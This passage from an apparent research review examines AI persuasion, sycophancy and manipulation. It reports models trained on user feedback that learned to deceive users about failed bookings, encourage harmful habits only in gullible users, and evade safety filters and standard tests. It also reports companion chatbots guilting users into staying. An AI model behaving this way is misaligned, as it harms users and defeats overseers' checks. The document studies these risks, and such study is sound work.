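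That comparison changes both the opponent and the opponent's access to personal facts. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than the human baseline, so adding the facts raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219). The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer significant. The corrected P value was 0.07, with a confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase. The results are therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personalisation or none.

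That was almost inevitable in a study this small, with 150 people in each of the two AI groups. If opinions on a 100-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for where people started, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about 35,000 people per group. When small studies do find a significant effect, they tend to overstate it if the true effect is small, because only an overestimate would be large enough to reach significance.

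The choice of comparison message explains much of the remaining difference between studies. Most of the studies by Matz and colleagues compared an advert that matched the reader with one that matched somebody else, and they acknowledge that the match may have helped or the mismatch may have hurt. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, included both a wrongly tailored message and a general one. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political messages, which moved opinion by 4.83 points when tailored to the reader's real attributes, 3.12 when tailored to false attributes, and 6.20 when written for no particular reader. Correct tailoring seems to add 1.7 points compared with wrong tailoring, but to reduce the effect by 1.4 points compared with a general message. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the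 general message clearly beat the wrongly tailored one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for charity appeals. Wrongly tailored appeals did worst throughout, and correctly tailored ones beat general ones in one of two studies.

In one study, Matz and colleagues compared general adverts with adverts written for each person's most pronounced trait. The tailored adverts raised what people said they would pay for a weekend in Rome by $117, but the difference for Nike trainers was not significant. They suggest that a holiday offers more to tailor than a shoe does, which is reasonable, and the same may be true of political issues.

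The kind of data also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. In a published letter, Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts's null result was to be expected because they had used simple demographic facts where psychological traits were needed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political views and are the data campaigns actually have. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) finds some support for the objection, since tests with demographic data gave null results and several with psychological data gave positive ones. The argument about what data campaigns have is also getting weaker, because a model can infer psychological traits from ordinary writing. Still, the *Science* experiments gave models each participant's own explanation of their opinion,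 and it is hard to see why an openness score would be a better guide to changing that opinion.

The psychological studies that found positive effects also tended to measure outcomes that are easier to change than policy views. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive an advert was, or what they would pay. When they used both measures, the effects on payment were usually weaker, and in their preregistered study they were not significant. Similarly, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their personality, but someone can find an advert appealing without changing their mind about the policy.

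Whether people read one message or hold a conversation explains the conflict less well. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a general message, a tailored message and two kinds of conversation about immigration and schools. All four moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others. In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single message. But personalisation added little in either format.

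Message length might matter more. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy and only one would move a particular voter. A model that knows nothing about the voter has an 80% chance of including that argument if it has room for eight, but only a 20% chance if it has room for two. Personal data would then help most in short messages, such as adverts or texts. The null result for 200-word messages counts somewhat against this idea, and none of these studies tested it directly.

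The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the question should be which kind of personalisation works best, because a persuader who knows the target has strictly more options than one who doesn't. That holds for an ideal persuader, who could always ignore the data and send the general message, but real models don't ignore it. When Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 argue for sanctions on China, the tailored messages moved people by 7.29 points and the general one by 11.94. Information about the user helps a system choose a better message only if the system also predicts correctly how that kind of person will respond, and GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes.

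The evidence suggests that the personal data tested so far adds about half a point to the persuasive effect of a political conversation, and that psychological profiles make some adverts more appealing. The *Science* experiments used models from May 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make better use of the same data.

### AI against expert persuaders

If general arguments account for most of the persuasive effect, it matters how good AI's general arguments are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively, using 18,978 text conversations. The models had instructions to supply information, the most effective strategy in the *Science* experiments.

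| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

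The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero only when the researchers made it reply about as slowly and briefly as they did. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, it waited about 92 seconds, wrote about 55 words, and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so this result alone can't show which of them mattered. But across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of words did.

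Some features of the experiment favoured the AI. The platform blocked copying and pasting to stop people from using AI text, and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A professional who could paste in prepared answers would be faster. The participants also did not know their persuaders, and people may listen more to a friend or a doctor they trust.

The study also bears on whether a conversation full of factual claims is as rational a form of persuasion as it looks. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. Participants could have rejected the evidence, but it seems they could not really examine 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

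### From opinions to actions

Most campaigns want votes, money or signatures, and changing opinions is a means to get them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used AI models to ask 14,779 people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

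The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. These correlations alone are weak evidence, because with 15 conditions a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.5. The reversal in the rankings is stronger evidence. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

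AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Its lead over such experienced fundraisers is impressive, but the canvassers had to work by typing, and a £1 bonus is easier to give away than one's own money.

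This gap between opinions and actions weakens the case that personalisation adds little. Nearly all the null results come from studies that measured opinions, and personalisation that has no added effect on those could still make people more likely to sign a petition or donate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* doesn't settle the question, because tailoring its charity appeals raised donations in one study but not the other.

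The experiments also don't test the use of personal data to choose whom to talk to. Because researchers must assign people to conversations at random, they measure only the gain from changing the words. The petition experiments changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and produced signatures mainly among people who already did. A campaign that knows who its supporters are can ask them to sign and save its arguments for everyone else. In the *Science* experiments, people who disagreed at the start moved 5.8 points more than the average participant, partly because they had more room to move. That difference is more than ten times the gain from personalised wording, and to exploit it a campaign needs to know only whether each person already agrees.

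### An experiment on unaware Reddit users

A team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had not agreed to take part in research. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the team's accounts posted 1,783 comments written by AI. Some accounts used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the system first researched the person who started the discussion and tailored its reply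 to them.

On this forum, people award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reports that the personalised comments had the highest success rate, at 18%. This is some evidence that tailored AI arguments can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment. It is little help in judging how much the tailoring added, because the ranking doesn't show how far ahead the personalised comments were, and the invented life stories may explain part of their success. People on this forum have also asked others to change their minds, so they are unusually open to persuasion.

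Moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). The main objection is that nobody had consented to being a research subject or to having a machine look into their background. The false identities made this worse, since members replied to what they took to be real accounts of rape or abuse. If manipulation means hidden influence, the experiment was a clear case of it, however good the arguments were.

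The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that team members had checked the comments for harmful content before posting. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team later dropped the study.

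The Zurich team's best argument is that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, so a realistic test has to be secret. But researchers can limit what they keep secret. In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants consented to a study of conversations without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. This design loses some realism, but much less than the team's defence implies. The team could also have tested tailored arguments without inventing a rape.

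### Do laboratory effects overstate real influence?

The main reason to think so is that participants were paid to discuss politics for around ten minutes, whereas a voter can ignore an unwanted message. Suppose a campaign writes to a million people, 2% of them stay for a full conversation, and the conversation moves those people by 10 points. The average shift across the million is 0.2 points. A video advert that half of the million watch, and that moves each viewer by half a point, does slightly better at 0.25. Also, nobody in these experiments put the other side's case afterwards, whereas in an election campaign the opposing sides can all use AI.

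The effects also fade. In the *Science* experiments, conversations with GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of their effect after a month. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with people who had talked to the expert persuaders or to AI five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

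Some of these objections have good answers. If participants had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear, the effect would probably not have lasted ten months, and people don't usually put their name and email address on a petition just to please a researcher. Participants in the *Science* experiments could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. Fading matters less if the conversation takes place in the week before a vote. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects on candidate preference than television-style video adverts usually have. Those participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning alone does not seem to give much protection.

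The attention argument is strongest against a campaign that has to find its own audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a chatbot company that wanted to influence its users would already have their attention. It might also influence them without intending to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

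Regular use could make up for the fading of persuasive effects if each conversation renews or adds to the effect of the last. It could also do very little if people change their views once and then stop, or if they tire of being argued with. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question for future research.

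## Training on user approval: a simulation and the GPT-4o update

A chatbot company can unintentionally teach its model to influence people by training it on their approval. Most chatbots let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can turn these marks into a *reward signal*, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The marks cost nothing to collect and come from the product's intended users. But they record how a user felt just after reading a reply, and the reply itself affects that feeling. A model can earn a thumbs-up by being useful, but also by flattering the user, hiding a mistake or talking the user into something, and training reinforces whichever behavior earned it.

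Developers have long trained models on the judgements of paid raters, who also have weaknesses that a model can exploit. But the model usually has no information about the particular rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users tell an assistant about themselves before they rate it, so it can learn tricks that depend on who the user is. In the formula for choosing a message, the rating is the value *V*, and the user model *u* describes the person giving it.

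### A simulation with four settings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had language models play its users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model replied to users whose situations Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
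2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down.
4. They updated the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely.

KTO needs only one label per reply, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, rather than a comparison between two replies. The researchers repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

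In the therapy setting, users described a habit such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage these habits. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

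In the booking setting, the model tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users could not see the error and gave low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if there had been no error, or to question whether the user should make the booking.

In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. If they went ahead, the simulation had them enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. This was a smaller change, because the model had already been fairly agreeable.

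The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, which surprised the researchers because these tactics had to arise through random variation in the model's replies, and its safety training worked against them. The same training also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. The booking result depends least on unusual users, because users can't penalise the model for lies they cannot see. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is the least realistic, because risky choices don't reliably make people happier with their chatbot.

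### Manipulating only the people it works on

Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to gamble, so the researchers also divided the users in the therapy setting into *gameable* users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. Notes at the start of each conversation described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

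One pair of examples comes from a model trained with 10% gameable users. A restaurant owner has gone three days without methamphetamine, is exhausted, and wonders whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as heavily dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but offered to help him find other ways of managing stress when the notes described him as open to them.

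Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary users rate an honest reply 0.8 and a manipulative one 0.2, while gameable users rate the honest reply 0.3 and the manipulative one 0.9. A model then gets the most approval by manipulating only the gameable users.

| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
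| Manipulative only with gameable users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

A model that could not tell users apart would do best by being honest. One that can tell them apart gains 0.012 in average rating, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice. The gain can still affect training, because training works on individual conversations. If the model is honest with everyone, gameable users give the lowest ratings, so all their conversations fall into the worst-rated sixteenth, which serves as the bad examples. Their conversations make up nearly a third of those examples, although only one user in fifty is gameable.

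The model also has to recognise gameable users. If a user has probability *p* of being gameable, manipulation earns 0.2 + 0.7*p* on average and honesty earns 0.8 − 0.5*p*, so manipulation earns more only when *p* is above 50%. To raise its estimate of *p* from 2% to above 50%, the model needs evidence that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes in the experiment provided this evidence because they described the two groups so differently.

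Williams and colleagues also tried subtler cues. When the groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, the model learned to manipulate the gameable users even faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful in the earlier setup. When nothing in the opening message separated the groups, the model had to tell them apart through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

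However, half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, so weak evidence was enough. With the invented ratings and only 2% of users gameable, a sign that appeared in 75% of gameable users and 20% of others would raise the probability that a user is gameable to just 7%. Three independent signs of that strength would raise it to 52%, and an assistant could collect that many if it remembered weeks of conversation.

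### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two standard tests of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In one, the model answers quiz questions, and the prompt sometimes adds that the user believes a wrong answer. In the other, the model gives feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, and the prompt sometimes adds that the user wrote it. The researchers also tested for toxicity by having the models finish sentences and scoring the results for abusive language. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had been gameable. With 2% gameable users in the therapy setting, the trained model scored the same as the original.

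These tests don't recreate the situations in which the harmful behaviour was rewarded. A quiz question contains no sign that the user is easily led, and a reply can politely encourage someone to gamble. The harmful behaviour did carry over to other situations. For example, the model trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings. But to find such behaviour, a tester needs to know roughly which situations to try, and outsiders rarely have access to the training conversations.

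Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had it write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, it reasoned that he needed to keep his job and that methamphetamine was the only way to do so. Although training had included no written reasoning, the model's reasons had shifted to fit the rewarded behaviour. The researchers pressed it hard in their instructions to explain its motives, so these explanations may not show how it chose its replies.

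### Two remedies and how they backfired

The first remedy was to mix examples from publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

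The second remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one with a list of principles and one that used harmful conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Although the researchers had told the filter that users could not see the errors and that hiding an error was deceptive, the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that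 remained.

A filter works like the penalty *λH* in the earlier formula, except that it penalises only the manipulation it can detect. Training then favours manipulation that the filter misses. Filters lowered the overall amount of harm, but the remaining harm may be harder to find.

### Would real users reward manipulation?

No real people took part in the simulation. A language model playing a gambler who wants encouragement will reward encouragement, so the simulation can't show how many real people would. The researchers answer that models may learn through training to identify even a small minority who do. That is a good answer if the minority is easy to recognise, as it was in their experiment. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human judgements can teach models to mislead their human judges on factual and coding questions.

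Evidence from real ratings partly supports them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. Users gave a thumbs-up to all three kinds more often than to conversations in general. This doesn't show that they would have disliked more careful replies, because nobody knows how they would have rated them.

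When a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know that the beliefs were false. But users who had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that were not really theirs gave ratings well below average, and many expressed regret. Some had sent personal messages that Claude had written and later felt that the words were not their own. Ratings given before users feel regret will not reflect it. Severe cases were rare, however. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs.

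Developers can also train on something more careful than raw thumbs data. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which predicts the replies that people prefer. It was designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it chose among up to 32 replies to prompts written to invite harmful ones. This changed the rate of harmful replies little. The preference model did not favour such replies, as users seemed to, but it gave little protection against them.

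Meta trained on reactions from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
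|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had not finished. The paper says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness.

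The Meta experiment confirms that training on real people's approval also rewards tricks that merely correlate with approval. The trick the model learned was silly and did little harm. It also cut conversations short, so training on minutes of use would not have rewarded it. Han and colleagues did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, but hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such users are likely to be.

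Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the model learned from the few people who react. This matters for targeting because if gameable users made up 2% of all users and reacted ten times as often as the others, they would supply 17% of the reactions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

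OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

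Several changes that are harmless individually could together favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The flattering reply scores higher overall once approval has more than 43% of the weight. If three changes each shift 15% of the weight to approval, any one alone leaves the honest reply well ahead, but together they put the flattering reply ahead.

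Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they also measured approval, so they could not show that users were approving of something bad for them.

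According to a *New York Times* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the new version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. But OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts may refer to different groups of testers. If the newspaper is right, the company overrode a specific warning and not just a vague unease.

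The April update probably made an existing tendency worse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who'd had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

The episode supports the simulation's main claim, that rewarding approval can make a model worse for its users in ways the usual tests miss. The support is limited, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. The episode also isn't evidence of targeting, since the flattery was so widespread and obvious that the company reversed the update within days. A model that flattered only the 2% of users most likely to reward it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

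After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Such tests should catch another model that flatters everybody, but the simulation suggests that they could miss one that flatters only certain kinds of users, unless the tests include those kinds of users.

### Do people generally prefer agreement?

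A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies. In one, HH-RLHF, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference for agreeable replies appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

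These results weaken the idea that people simply like flattery. But the third dataset, Chatbot Arena, collects votes from real users on an open website, so it is the closest of the three to thumbs data. When those users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 points. Williams's team had also used HH-RLHF as safety data in their first remedy. The dataset's slight lean towards agreement may have made that remedy less effective, although the other safety dataset they tried did not work much better.

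Replacing users with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded replies that validated the user's views or avoided correcting errors. After training on rules emphasising these values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite. The effect is small, even though the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it.

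### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies found that memory and personal context often do increase sycophancy, though the amount varies greatly between models. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents with memory, this kind of sycophancy is distinctive because an opinion the user gave months ago can bias an answer even if today's question doesn't mention it.

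Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. They asked models for personal advice and measured how often the models avoided saying the person asking had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile of the student raised that rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student, so some of the effect may come from having any earlier conversation.

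Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these causes more carefully, using 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced it. All 14 models became more sycophantic when given the user's own profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across the models. Sycophancy therefore depends heavily on how a company trains its model, and low rates are possible.

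The same study found a mild form of the selectivity seen in the simulation. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Each of its 200 sycophancy tests combines stored notes about a user's beliefs or identity with a neutral question. The benchmark also tests whether models use relevant memories.

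| Model | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 5% |

The median sycophancy failure rate across all 18 models was 98%. These figures exaggerate how often a single reply fails, because a model failed a test if any of three replies was sycophantic. The failure rate for single replies was between 26% and 59% for GPT-5.2, and between 72% and 98% for a model at the median, where the lower figures assume that the three replies were independent. The researchers say that the sycophancy tests approximate the risk in real use, but they chose the tests by searching for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. The tests are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often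 users meet the problem. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by showing the model only the memories whose wording closely matched the question. The strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Instructing the model to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts gave a better balance. With such a rule, an assistant can remember that someone believes their business plan is certain to succeed without counting that belief as evidence that it will.

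## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps are chatbots that companies sell as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they do better when people stay longer and come back. Flattering users and making it harder for them to leave both help keep them on the app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

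### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which signals that they are about to leave while the app can still reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common this is by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". These expressions appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

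About one conversation in eight across the three apps contained a farewell. The paper later says that nearly a quarter of users across the three say goodbye, but that is true only of Cleverbot. In the longest conversations, the rate passed 50%. This is partly because a longer conversation has more chances to contain one of the 60 expressions, but it also suggests that an app receives farewells most often from the people who use it most.

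### How six apps replied

The researchers then tested how popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with an app's chatbot and then sending a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies to farewells at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The abstract reports manipulation in 37% of 1,200 farewells, but 37% is the rate for the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. The rate across all six was 31%.

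| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Protesting that it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
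| Restraining the user | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

The abstract also calls these "real farewells", although a language model played the user. The replies still came from the real apps, so the bigger limitation is that each conversation was a short chat with a new user. These chats show how the apps behave by default, but they provide little evidence of how the apps treat someone who has used them for a year.

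For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat logs. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.ai, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She said the threat scared her even though she knew the companion was not a real person. The researchers recruited on social media and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common such farewells and threats are.

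### Did anyone design the tactics?

The audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show why they wrote it, and De Freitas and colleagues leave that question open. A developer may have told the chatbots to keep people talking. Training on engagement or approval may have rewarded clingy replies. The chatbots may also be imitating fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay.

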